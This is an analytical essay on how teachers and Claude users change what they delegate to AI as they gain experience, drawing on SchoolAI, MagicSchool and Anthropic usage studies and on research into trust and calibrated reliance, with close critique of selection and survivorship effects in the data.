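# How users' growing expertise changes what they delegate to AI

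## What people hand over to AI, and how reliance is measured

People who use AI systems at work have to decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to check the results. Beginners and experienced users decide differently, as do people who know a subject well and people who don't, but these differences are not consistent. Among 9,000 American teachers on the education platform SchoolAI, regular users shifted their time from chatbots that talk to students to tools that help the teacher, according to GovTech's *Stanford Study*, a news report on the research. Programmers, by contrast, seem to give AI more freedom as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

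Delegation, in the broad sense, means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that the user would otherwise handle. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for cases where someone adopts an AI's recommendation or framing into a decision that matters, with little checking or thought. Under that definition, asking for background information would not count, though acting on the answer might. The broad sense is more useful for comparing teachers with programmers because it doesn't specify how much users check the AI's work, which may change with experience.

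### Where the output goes

Suppose a mother emails a teacher to ask why her son's mark in fractions has dropped. AI could be used in three ways here. In direct-to-recipient use, AI output reaches another person without the user reviewing it first. For example, the school might run a chatbot that reads the gradebook and answers parents by itself, and the teacher sees the reply the next day or never. In reviewed drafting, the user checks the output before sending it. The teacher might paste the email and the boy's marks into an assistant, notice that the draft blames missing homework when he had in fact been ill, and correct the line before sending the reply. In self-assistance, the output goes only to the user, who uses it to think, plan or learn. The teacher might ask the assistant which mistakes keep turning up in the boy's last three quizzes, think about the answer, and phone the mother.

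The routes differ in who can catch a mistake. The mother would have to catch the chatbot's mistakes without having seen the quizzes, while the teacher can catch mistakes in the draft if she reads it properly. Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's Generative AI for Education Hub and worked on the SchoolAI study, similarly argued to GovTech that a teacher can filter AI output through long experience, whereas a student is still building judgment. Self-assistance looks safest on this view, and often will be, but the teacher could still repeat a wrong diagnosis of the boy's trouble with fractions on the phone, giving it her authority. If she adopted the framing without checking it, that would be delegation even in Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's narrow sense.

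The amount of work handed over is a separate matter. A chatbot that answers parents directly may only confirm the date of a parents' evening, while a teacher using AI for self-assistance may have it analyse every quiz the class took that term. A teacher who switches from the first use to the second gives the AI far more work, even though it no longer deals with parents. The amount of work includes both labour and decisions, and a person can hand over the labour while keeping the decisions. In the coding sessions that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it.

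So the teacher logs are mostly evidence about the route, and the programmer logs are mostly evidence about how much the agent may do before someone steps in. Both findings could be true of the same person.

SchoolAI's tools for teachers include lesson generators, grading aids and quiz builders, but the quizzes go to students. A teacher who checks a quiz first is doing reviewed drafting, while giving it to students unchecked is direct-to-recipient use. The same distinction applies to messages. Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, which covers a rival platform, lists administration and communication among the main types of tool in the ten that its most active teachers use most. A move from student chatbots to teacher tools is therefore not necessarily a move towards self-assistance, and a record of which tool a teacher opened does not show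 which kind of use took place.

### Kinds of experience

"Experienced user" can mean someone who has used a particular AI system for a long time (tool experience, or tenure) or someone who knows the subject of the task, whatever their history with AI (domain expertise). It can also mean someone who knows how AI systems generally work, where they tend to fail, and how to write a good request, which researchers usually call AI literacy.

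Anthropic's coding study rates users' expertise in the task at hand, which can differ from their seniority or programming skill. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The study had a model read each session and rate the user's expertise from how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user or the agent tended to correct the other. This is a sensible way to estimate domain expertise when researchers can't interview the users. However, people also learn to write precise directions by using AI, so the rating may partly reflect that practice.

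Subject expertise and experience with automation may affect reliance in opposite ways. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tended to follow poor ones. By contrast, *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review by Lee and See, describes a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Pilots also differ from students in training and occupation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience with automation. A finding about how long people have used a tool is therefore not a basis for predicting what a subject expert will do in her first week with it.

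*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) notes that domain knowledge and AI literacy might make up for, strengthen or weaken each other depending on the task, and that few studies have examined how they combine.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what the person does with the agent's output. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence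 in one's own ability also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

Experiments show a gap between how much people say they trust an AI and how much it influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the participant's own circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and rankings moved towards the AI's. Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness showed no detectable change, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. Because several rankings were defensible, the experiment doesn't show whether moving towards the AI's ranking was a mistake.

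Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Suppose a teacher trusts an assistant moderately for everything, but it writes tactful emails and miscounts marks. The teacher's trust may be about right on average, but it is too low for the emails and too high for the marks. Calibrated reliance is the corresponding behaviour, which means relying on the AI where it is likely to be right and not where it is likely to be wrong.

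Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms "misuse", for overreliance on automation, and "disuse", for neglecting or underusing it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

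Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms, which become a problem when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, the operator hears about ten false alarms for every true one. An operator could easily learn to ignore such an alarm, though doing so may still be an error.

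Both terms compare reliance with performance, so heavy reliance is not misuse in itself. Judging reliance requires knowing when the advice was right. A person can follow or reject advice, and the advice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and the AI disagrees with each person's first answer on 100 questions. For each person, the AI is right on 80 of those questions, and the person accepts its answer 80 times. The outcome names in the table come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice.

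| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepts right advice (correct adherence) | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects right advice (detrimental override) | 4 | 16 |
| Accepts wrong advice (detrimental adherence) | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice (corrective override) | 16 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Final answers right, out of 100 | 92 | 68 |

Ben accepts four in five pieces of advice whether they are right or wrong, so he is no better than chance at telling good advice from bad. He would have done better by always following the AI, which scores 80, less than Ana.

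Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information; a higher level is over-reliance and a lower one is under-reliance. A person can lose points by relying on the AI too much or too little (reliance loss), or by accepting its recommendations in the wrong cases at a given level of reliance (discrimination loss).

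If the questions contain enough information to tell all the good advice from the bad, the rational decision-maker accepts 80 recommendations and scores 100. A decision-maker who doesn't look at individual questions does best by always following the AI, which scores 80. The 20-point difference is the unit of loss. Ana falls 8 points short of the ideal, a loss of 0.4 units, and Ben falls 32 short, a loss of 1.6. Both losses are entirely discrimination loss, because Ana and Ben accept recommendations at the right overall rate. Someone who accepted all 100 would lose one unit, all of it reliance loss. Telling Ben how accurate the AI is on average would not help him, because he already accepts the right number of recommendations.

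A single score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people are able to tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations to the advice raised the score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how readily they followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that participants got better at telling the two apart.

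### What logs and experiments can show

Telemetry, the records that a product collects automatically, covers real work by very large numbers of people, often over months. Unlike surveys, it doesn't depend on people remembering and reporting their own habits. But it mostly lacks a record of what the right decision was. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and offers this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. That may be true, but the same post says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. The approval log alone therefore can't distinguish careful review from habit.

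The change announced in the post also makes later logs harder to interpret. When a product asks for permission less often by default, recorded autonomy can rise even if users don't trust the agent any more than before. Researchers can partly fill this gap by looking for signs that the work succeeded. Anthropic looked for passing tests and committed code, but could not tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

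Experimenters know the right answer because they choose the questions. They usually record a participant's first answer, show the advice, and let the participant revise, which separates the advice's influence from agreement that already existed. For numerical estimates, they can use weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first answer. However, experiments are less realistic than everyday use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers and about 7 only simulated the AI. Most of this evidence therefore describes novices, which is a serious gap for a question about expertise.

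This method is even harder to apply to chat assistants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the usual designs assume that a person accepts or rejects a recommendation at one clear moment. In a long conversation, someone may keep one sentence, discard the next, and adopt the AI's framing of the problem without taking any particular suggestion. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking the AI's influence from turn to turn and measuring how much of its text remains in the final version. They would also judge open-ended uses by whether people reached their goals, sometimes weeks later.

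Comparisons between new and experienced users can mislead even when reliance is measured well, because the two groups may contain different kinds of people. Suppose 100 teachers join a platform in August. Half spend 60% of their time there on student chatbots and the other half spend 20%, so the average is 40%. By November, 40 of the heavier chatbot users and 10 of the others have quit. The average among the remaining 50 is 28%, even though none of them has changed their habits. This is survivorship bias, one form of the wider problem of selection. People who join early or log in most may also have differed from other users from the start.

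Quitting on that scale is realistic. Stanford SCALE's *Stanford Study Reveals AI’s Growing Place In K–12 Classrooms* reports that about a third of the SchoolAI teachers stopped after their third day. GovTech notes that the heaviest users bypassed most student tools from the start, which suggests they already differed from the other teachers. Comparing each teacher who stayed with her own first weeks removes the leavers from the calculation, but her use could still change because she needs different things in November than in August, whatever she has learned about AI.

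## Teachers on SchoolAI: from student chatbots to tools for the teacher

SchoolAI is an American platform where teachers can set up chatbots for their students and use AI for their own work. Benjamin Leiva, Chris Agnew and Susanna Loeb of Stanford University studied its usage logs for about 9,000 US teachers who joined between 1 August and 15 September 2024, following each for 90 days. They published the results in August 2025 in a brief, *How K-12 Educators Are Actually Engaging with AI*, which SchoolAI (2025) promoted on social media.

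The researchers grouped the teachers by the number of days they used the platform. The brief's charts, posted online under the username Benjaleivas, include *Distribution of Teachers by Active Days on SchoolAI*, which explains that the cut-offs follow what the researchers saw as natural divisions between people who try the platform once, people who come back without forming a habit, people who use it regularly, and the top 1%. The group sizes below come from another chart, *Platform Usage Times, by Teacher Engagement Level*, except for the single-day group. Its size is roughly what remains of the full sample of 9,081 teachers reported in SchoolAI's *Teacher adoption that scales district-wide*.

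| Group | Active days out of 90 | Teachers | Published share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-day users | 1 | about 1,400 | 16% |
| Trial users | 2–7 | 3,884 | 43% |
| Regular users | 8–49 | 3,674 | 41% |
| Power users | 50 or more | 88 | 1% |

The researchers could assign these labels only at the end of the 90 days. A power user had to log in on the equivalent of about four in five weekdays. Most of the other teachers used SchoolAI as needed. GovTech reports that about a third of the sample was active in any given week.

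### How the researchers measured time

Across the whole sample, teachers spent 37% of their time on productivity tools such as lesson generators, 27% on assistants they could chat with about grading or ideas, and 23% on student chatbots, according to SchoolAI's *Stanford study tracks real teacher behavior across 9,000 educators*. The other 13% went to reference materials, the homepage and login pages, and activity the researchers could not classify. Tools for the teacher therefore took up 64% of the time for new and experienced users combined.

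These percentages are based on "runs", which Benjaleivas, in *Teacher's Platform Time Allocation by Tool*, defines as continuous periods in which a teacher uses one feature before switching to another or ending the session for the day. The researchers added up the runs for each feature. They removed runs more than two standard deviations from the feature's average length, since a very long run may only mean that someone left a tab open. They also dropped each teacher's last run of the day, unless it was her only one, because the logs don't record when she stopped looking at the screen.

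These are reasonable ways to clean up messy data, but they could affect the comparison between new and experienced users. Suppose a teacher spends 12 minutes on the lesson generator, 8 on the quiz builder, and finally 20 on a student chatbot. The rule drops that last run, so all her counted time is on teacher tools. If she had opened only the chatbot that day, its 20 minutes would have counted in full. A teacher who starts by trying one feature at a time and later uses several in a morning could therefore appear to change her preferences when she has only rearranged her work. The rule could also understate her use of teacher tools if she tends to finish on one.

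### Regular users and power users

The claim that teachers turn to teacher-facing tools as they gain experience rests on two findings, only one of which shows a change. Regular users, the 41% who logged in on 8 to 49 days, moved towards these tools over time and were spending nearly 70% of their time on them by their 15th day on the platform, according to SchoolAI's summary. Power users spent over 80% of their time on them from the start.

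In its summary, SchoolAI conflates a change that came with experience and a preference that power users had from the start. It describes teachers shifting towards teacher support as they gained experience, and gives the example of power users, who spent over half their time with AI assistants. But a press release from SchoolAI (2025) specifies that this was over half of their *initial* time, about twice the average for the whole sample. Power users already had this preference when they started, so they cannot have learned it from using the platform.

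Selection explains the power users' preferences better than heavy use does. A teacher who wants help with planning has a reason to open SchoolAI every school day, while one who wants a chatbot for her class on volcanoes needs it only when she teaches that topic. The first teacher will have more active days, and so become a power user, because she prefers to use the platform for planning. It would be a mistake to conclude that heavy use gave her that preference.

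ChatGPT had been public for almost two years when these teachers joined SchoolAI, so some of them had probably already worked out what they wanted from AI. The platform's logs start on the day a teacher joins, so experienced chatbot users and beginners both appear as new users. The finding also rests on only 88 people, who are unusual by definition, so it would be unwise to generalize from them to the other 9,000.

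### The size of the shift

Regular users reached nearly 70%, but the written summaries don't give their starting share, so we can't easily tell how far they moved. That share appears only as part of a curve in Benjaleivas's chart in *How Regular/Power Users Spend Their Time on Each Feature*, and the accompanying notes don't give a number. The overall figure of 64% is a poor substitute because it averages over every group and all 90 days, including the later days, when regular users had already shifted. They moved by about six percentage points if they began at 64%, but by about 20 if they began at 50%, which would be a much more interesting result.

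The share of time spent on teacher tools can also rise without the share spent on student chatbots falling. New users may spend more time on the homepage and reference materials while they learn their way around. Suppose a teacher spends 60% of her time on teacher tools on her first day, 20% on student chatbots and 20% on everything else. By her 15th day, "everything else" has shrunk to 7%. If she still spends three minutes on teacher tools for every minute on student chatbots, their shares are now about 70% and 23%. Both have risen, though her preference between them hasn't changed. GovTech reports that lighter users often spent significant time on student chatbots and that regular users spent less, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole shift. But the ratio of time on teacher tools to time on student chatbots would be a better measure of the shift than the share of total time.

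The most serious problem is survivorship, because fewer teachers remain on day 15 than on day one. The chart's horizontal axis, labelled "Days Using Platform", ends at around 45 although the study lasted 90 days, so it apparently counts only the days a teacher used the platform. If so, a teacher who logged in on eight days counts as a regular user but is not included in the day 15 figure. The chart's lower panel shows how many teachers were active on each day and separates out those whose activity the researchers could not track because their runs were incomplete.

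The published figure could arise without any teacher changing their habits, if regular users who spend less of their time on teacher tools are more likely to drop out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 regular users, half always spend 75% of their time on teacher tools and half always spend 50%, so the average on day one is 62.5%. If 400 of the 75% group and 100 of the 50% group reach a 15th day, the average among those who remain is 70%. Teachers would drop out a few at a time, so the average would rise gradually, and a smooth curve therefore isn't evidence that individuals were learning.

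Comparing how teachers who reached a 15th active day used SchoolAI then and in their first few days would remove the effect of dropout, but not the effect of the school calendar. A teacher with 18 evenly spaced active days reaches her 15th after about 75 calendar days, between mid-October and the end of November, when she may have reports to write.

Regular users' habits probably still shifted somewhat, since teachers likely learned something in their first weeks about which tools suited them. But the published numbers are compatible with anything from a small adjustment to a substantial change, and they don't separate the effect of teachers learning from the effect of teachers dropping out.

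### The teacher's time and the students' time

These percentages describe how teachers spend their own time, and a student chatbot takes little of it once it is running. On SchoolAI, the teacher builds a chatbot, which the company calls a Space, and writes its rules. Students then talk to it, and the teacher can watch their conversations live. She doesn't approve each reply before a student reads it, so this is direct-to-recipient use, even when she supervises it well.

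Suppose a teacher spends an hour in her first week building a chatbot about volcanoes and another hour on lesson plans. In weeks two through five, 30 students each talk to the chatbot for ten minutes a week. The teacher spends five minutes a week checking their conversations and still spends an hour a week on lesson plans.

| | Week 1 | Each of weeks 2–5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher's time on the student chatbot | 60 min | 5 min |
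| Teacher's time on planning tools | 60 min | 60 min |
| Student chatbot's share of teacher's time | 50% | 8% |
| Students' time with the chatbot | 0 min | 300 min |

The teacher now spends almost no time on student chatbots, though student use has grown from nothing to five hours a week. She has to use the teacher tools each time she wants another lesson plan, so over a school term those tools will tend to make up a growing share of the logs. This effect gets stronger the longer a chatbot stays in use.

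It matters how much teachers reuse what they build, and whether students use it. SchoolAI analysed more than 23,000 Spaces from the 2024–25 school year, but that count doesn't measure how long classes kept using each one. Evidence from a different product suggests that ten minutes per student may be too high an estimate. K-12 Dive's *AI tutor access alone doesn’t equate to student gains, study says* describes a Stanford study of an AI tutor in two school districts, where students averaged 2.18 and 5.23 minutes a week. Only about 61% of the students in one district and 53% in the other used it at all, even with time set aside in the timetable. At those rates, a class of 30 would still spend between 65 and 157 minutes a week with the chatbot, many times the teacher's five minutes.

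The low figures also suggest another reason for teachers to lose interest in student chatbots. A teacher who spends an hour building one and finds that her students talk to it for two minutes a week may reasonably decide to spend the next hour on something else. She would have learned about her students' interest rather than about the risks of letting AI talk to them.

Logs of student activity would help distinguish between these possibilities. The Stanford researchers told GovTech in 2025 that they planned to examine how students use the platform, and expected that students' patterns might differ from teachers'.

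### Agnew's explanation

Agnew told GovTech that the trend reflects a "human in the loop" approach, in which a person checks the AI's output before it is used. On this account, regular users come to prefer teacher tools because an experienced teacher, rather than a student, filters the output.

This is a good argument for using AI this way, but it is untested as an explanation of why these teachers did so, because the logs don't record their reasons. A teacher who stopped using student chatbots because she saw one mislead a pupil would look the same in the logs as a teacher who stopped because they were tedious to set up.

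Agnew's explanation also combines two kinds of experience that the study would need to separate. Filtering depends on domain expertise, such as knowing which mistakes children make with fractions, but the logs measure only tool experience, in days on SchoolAI. A teacher with 25 years in the classroom can filter a lesson plan on her first day with the platform. If teachers chose teacher tools because they could filter the output, veterans should favour them from the start, and the first 15 days on the platform should make little difference. Perhaps teachers need a few weeks to learn how much filtering the output needs. To test this, researchers would need to know how long each person had taught and how much they changed the AI's drafts.

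Most activity fell on weekday mornings, although teachers usually plan and mark after hours. This timing only hints at how they used the AI. Agnew, a former teacher, imagines people using it to think through the day ahead, which would be self-assistance. SchoolAI's summary treats the pattern as a sign of use during teaching. The data would also fit a teacher generating a worksheet ten minutes before class, with very little time to filter anything.

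### What teachers ask for

A later study by the same group, *What K-12 Educators Are Actually Prompting AI* (Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 150,000 prompts that over 4,400 teachers wrote to SchoolAI's assistants in October 2024. It included only teachers who had been active on more than one day and had used at least one chat assistant. The study did not cover student chatbots, so it describes only the time teachers spent on teacher-facing tools.

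Leiva and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, classify the prompts by intent, with categories from a study of ChatGPT users, and by topic, with categories from a study of how educators use AI. Just over half the prompts were "Doing", meaning the teacher wanted the AI to produce something. Another 31% were "Asking", where the teacher wanted information or advice, and 15% were "Expressing", where the teacher shared a thought without requesting anything. About two in five prompts concerned curriculum and content, and 6.2% were for drafting emails to parents and similar professional documents.

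"Asking" is close to self-assistance. When a teacher asks what a cotton broker did, she gets the answer and decides how to use it. "Doing" is harder to classify because it seems to cover both material for the teacher and material for students. One teacher wanted a good lesson for introducing the French Revolution, which she would presumably read before teaching the class herself. Another wanted a paragraph about *The Hobbit* that used eight particular words, which students would probably read in the AI's own words.

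A single conversation can also move between using the AI to think, to prepare material for students and to write to parents. Leiva and colleagues describe how a teacher might ask the teacher assistant for help with an activity, adapt it for students who read below grade level, and then have the assistant draft an email to families about the assignment. In the earlier log study, all of this would have counted as teacher-facing use.

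Counting prompts also distorts comparisons between tasks. SchoolAI's essay-grading assistant had a median of ten teacher messages per conversation, which the researchers attribute to teachers submitting at least one prompt per student essay. Grading 30 essays may therefore count as 30 prompts, while planning a week of lessons may count as one.

The study compares light and heavy users' choice of assistants but not their intentions, so it can't show whether teachers ask more and order less as they gain experience. Among teachers who started two or three conversations that month, 16% used both the general-purpose assistant and a specialised one, compared with 27.7% of those who started four or more. That may reflect growing sophistication, but people who start more conversations also have more opportunities to try a second tool, which alone could explain the difference.

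### Leaving recipients behind, or standing in between

Stanford SCALE studied a much larger sample of committed users on MagicSchool, a competitor of SchoolAI. The sample was about 87,000 US educators who made up the most active 5% on the platform between May 2023 and November 2025. Each had used it on at least 52 days. Spread evenly over two and a half years, 52 days is about five in every 90, and the SchoolAI study would have counted educators at that pace only as trial users.

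These heavy users' most-used tool was Raina, a general-purpose assistant, with about 18% of all conversations. Text Rewriter, which changes the length or reading level of a text, was second, and Writing Feedback, which comments on student work, was third. Tools for writing emails were also in the top ten. Raina can help a teacher think without anyone else seeing the result, but the heavy users also still used AI to produce things for other people. A simplified text usually goes to a student who struggles with the original, comments on an essay go to its writer, and an email goes to a parent or a colleague.

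Heavy users of MagicSchool also tend to teach older students. Elementary teachers make up 43% of all teachers on the platform but 32.1% of the highly active group, while high-school teachers make up 26.6% of all teachers and 31.6% of the highly active group. Elementary teachers use the communication tools more, and teachers of older students use the feedback and assessment tools more. Heavy users would therefore tend to use AI less for emails and more for feedback on essays than users overall, even if no teacher had changed her habits. The SchoolAI figures could reflect a similar effect, since a chatbot that suits 16-year-olds may be of little use to six-year-olds.

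A survey that SchoolAI ran in February 2026 does compare newer and longer-standing users on particular tasks. *Teacher Outcomes and SchoolAI Tenure* covers 390 teachers, of whom 257 had used the platform for less than a year and 133 for longer. The longer-standing users reported saving more time every week on every task in the survey:

| Hours saved per week | Under one year | One year or more |
|---|---:|---:|
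| Lesson planning | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Adapting work to different students | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Grading and feedback | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Messages to parents | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Administration | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Total | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Feedback and parent messages together account for about 35% of the hours that newer users reported saving and about 38% for longer-standing users. The difference is too small to suggest that experienced users shift towards using AI for work that reaches other people, but there is also no sign that they withdraw from it.

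The survey has other weaknesses as evidence. Teachers estimated their own savings, and those who had given up on SchoolAI were less likely to respond. Longer-standing users were also more committed, either from the start or because they had become so. Of these users, 64% used the platform regularly or for most of their planning, against 38% of newer users. Teachers with more experience of the tool rated its effect on their productivity higher, while those with more domain expertise, measured by years in the classroom, rated it very slightly lower.

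Taken together, the evidence fits teachers acting as intermediaries between the AI and the recipient better than teachers keeping the AI to themselves. As intermediaries, they stop building chatbots for their students, or at least spend less time on them, and have the AI write worksheets, comments or emails that they then pass on. This change is worthwhile if they read what they pass on, but none of these studies recorded whether they did. If a teacher pastes an AI's comments under an essay without reading them, the student receives unreviewed output, just as they would from a chatbot.

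How often this happens probably varies with the task. A teacher can check a three-line email to a parent in a few seconds, and she already knows the relevant facts, such as whether the student was ill last week. To check a comment on an essay, she has to read the essay, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid. Writing Feedback accounts for around one in ten conversations among the most active middle- and high-school teachers on MagicSchool.

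## Long-time users of chat assistants: fewer orders, more back-and-forth

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier gave it fewer outright orders than newer users did. The study covers one million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. It had to infer from the conversations how much people handed over, because users of a general chat assistant type everything into the same box, whereas teachers on SchoolAI choose between tools built for different purposes.

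### Five ways of working with Claude

Anthropic sorts conversations into five interaction types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as "translate this document", and adds little afterwards. In a feedback loop, the user reacts to the result until it is right, for example by asking for a more casual version of an email Claude has edited. Anthropic groups these two types as automation, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user.

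The other three types are augmentation, where Claude complements the user's abilities. In task iteration, the user and Claude develop a piece of work together. In validation, the user asks for feedback on their own work, and in learning, they ask for an explanation. Feedback loops and task iteration are similar enough that a classifier could easily confuse them.

The percentages below come from Anthropic's comparison table, which Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces. The two totals are sums of the rows above them.

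| Share of conversations | Under six months | Six months or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| *Automation, total* | 49.8% | 41.5% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| *Augmentation, total* | 50.2% | 58.5% |
| For work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Judged successful | 66.7% | 73.1% |

Directive use is 8.7 percentage points lower among long-time users. Learning and validation account for 4.6 points of that difference and task iteration for 3.7, so about half of it comes from long-time users more often asking Claude to explain or check something. These figures are evidence against Anthropic's suggestion a year earlier that automated use might be typical of experienced, sophisticated users.

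Long-time users still gave Claude about as much freedom as newer users did. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.40 for long-time users and 3.42 for newer ones. A later Anthropic report, on usage in spring 2026, helps explain why giving fewer orders did not mean giving less freedom. Translations and calculations scored lowest for autonomy, because the task largely fixes the answer, while apps, games and presentations scored among the highest. A user who goes back and forth with Claude over a presentation may therefore let it make dozens of decisions, many more than it makes in a translation it does alone.

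The two groups also brought different tasks. Requests about AI research, revising manuscripts and startup fundraising came from users with some of the longest average tenures, while haikus, sports scores and party food were typical of newer users. Getting a sports score doesn't take several rounds, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the 8.7-point gap in directive use. The shift from personal use and coursework to work can't explain the whole gap, because it involves only 7.3 points of conversations, and directive use would fall by that much only if every non-work conversation were directive and no work conversation were. But differences between tasks within each category could explain much more, and the comparison of interaction types doesn't adjust for them.

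Long-time users may also give fewer orders in chat because they now give them in other products. Anthropic reports that coding was moving from Claude.ai to its API, the interface for developers, where Claude Code accounts for a large share of traffic. How people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, another of the company's agent products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A person who used both would appear to collaborate in the chat logs and delegate in the Claude Code logs. Experienced Claude Code users also let the agent act with fewer approvals.

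The timing of the sample may also have affected the gap between newer and long-time users. Across all Claude.ai users, directive use fell from 39% to 32% between August and November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. That drop is nearly as large as the gap, and three months of extra practice seems unlikely to explain it. The February sample also coincided with Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts, which attracted first-time users who leaned towards personal use, according to Business Data Solutions. The newer group may therefore have included more casual users than usual.

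Tenure here means time since sign-up, which is a rough guide to practice. Someone who opened an account in 2024 but forgot about it until February counts as a long-time user, despite having had less practice than a newer user who had used Claude all day since October.

### Are long-time users more successful?

According to Anthropic's summary, long-time users have a 10% higher success rate. That figure is relative, since their rate was 73.1% and the other group's was 66.7%, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. Anthropic estimated the gap in three regressions to see how much of it came from the tasks people chose.

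Without adjustments, the estimated difference is about 5 points. Comparing people only within the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, reduces it to about 3 points.

A simplified example shows how the mix of tasks could account for the other two points. Newer users succeed at 60% of valuations and 80% of edits, and long-time users at 63% and 83%. If newer users bring six valuations for every four edits, and long-time users bring equal numbers of each, their overall success rates are 68% and 73%. Three points of that five-point gap come from long-time users' higher success rate at each task, and two come from their larger share of edits, the task Claude does better.

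The third regression also controls for the model, the country, and whether the conversation was for work, personal use or coursework, and the estimate rises to about 4 points. This can happen when long-time users are over-represented in countries or uses where success is rarer. Four points is about 6% of the newer users' success rate, so the headline figure of 10% overstates the advantage that remains after adjustment.

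Adjusting for the task may also remove some real learning. A user who finds out which jobs Claude does well, and brings it more of those, has become better at delegating. The second regression treats this calibrated reliance the same way as a difference in occupation.

Claude itself judges whether each conversation succeeded, using only the transcript, so it can't check whether the user found a mistake in the answer the next day. If a user accepts a wrong answer without complaint, the conversation may look like a success.

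Research on another assistant shows that such judgements can be unreliable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label whether conversations completed the user's task, then labelled a sample of 300 themselves. They agreed with each other on 62% of labels, while one agreed with the model on 52% and the other on 39%. They had deliberately included many apparent failures in the sample; for an ordinary mix of conversations, they estimate agreement with the model at 72% and 81%. Many of the conversations that the model marked as incomplete had no task to complete, such as one where the user only typed "Hi". Anthropic's measure comes from a different model, but if it has the same weakness, part of the long-time users' advantage may be that they state clearer tasks.

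Even a perfect measure of success wouldn't show whether users had learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that its sample excludes people who signed up a year earlier and gave up. Comparing users within the same task doesn't remove differences in their backgrounds, since a financial analyst and a student can both ask for a company valuation.

One of Anthropic's own trends suggests that selection matters. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost one year for every additional year since sign-up. A year of using Claude is unlikely to improve someone's writing as much as a year of school, so it is more likely that people with more education or more technical work joined earlier.

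### Orders and recipients

The interaction type describes how the user and Claude produced something, and the logs don't record what happened to it afterwards. A tenant who orders a translation of his landlord's letter and reads it himself is making a directive request, but he is using AI for self-assistance. A manager who spends eight rounds on an email to her staff about redundancies is iterating, but the email is direct-to-recipient use.

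Learning and validation come closest to self-assistance, because the user wants to understand something or improve their own work. The extra 4.6 points among long-time users are therefore the best sign in these data of a move toward self-assistance. Direct-to-recipient use, such as automated sales outreach, is more likely to appear in the API traffic, which the tenure comparison doesn't cover.

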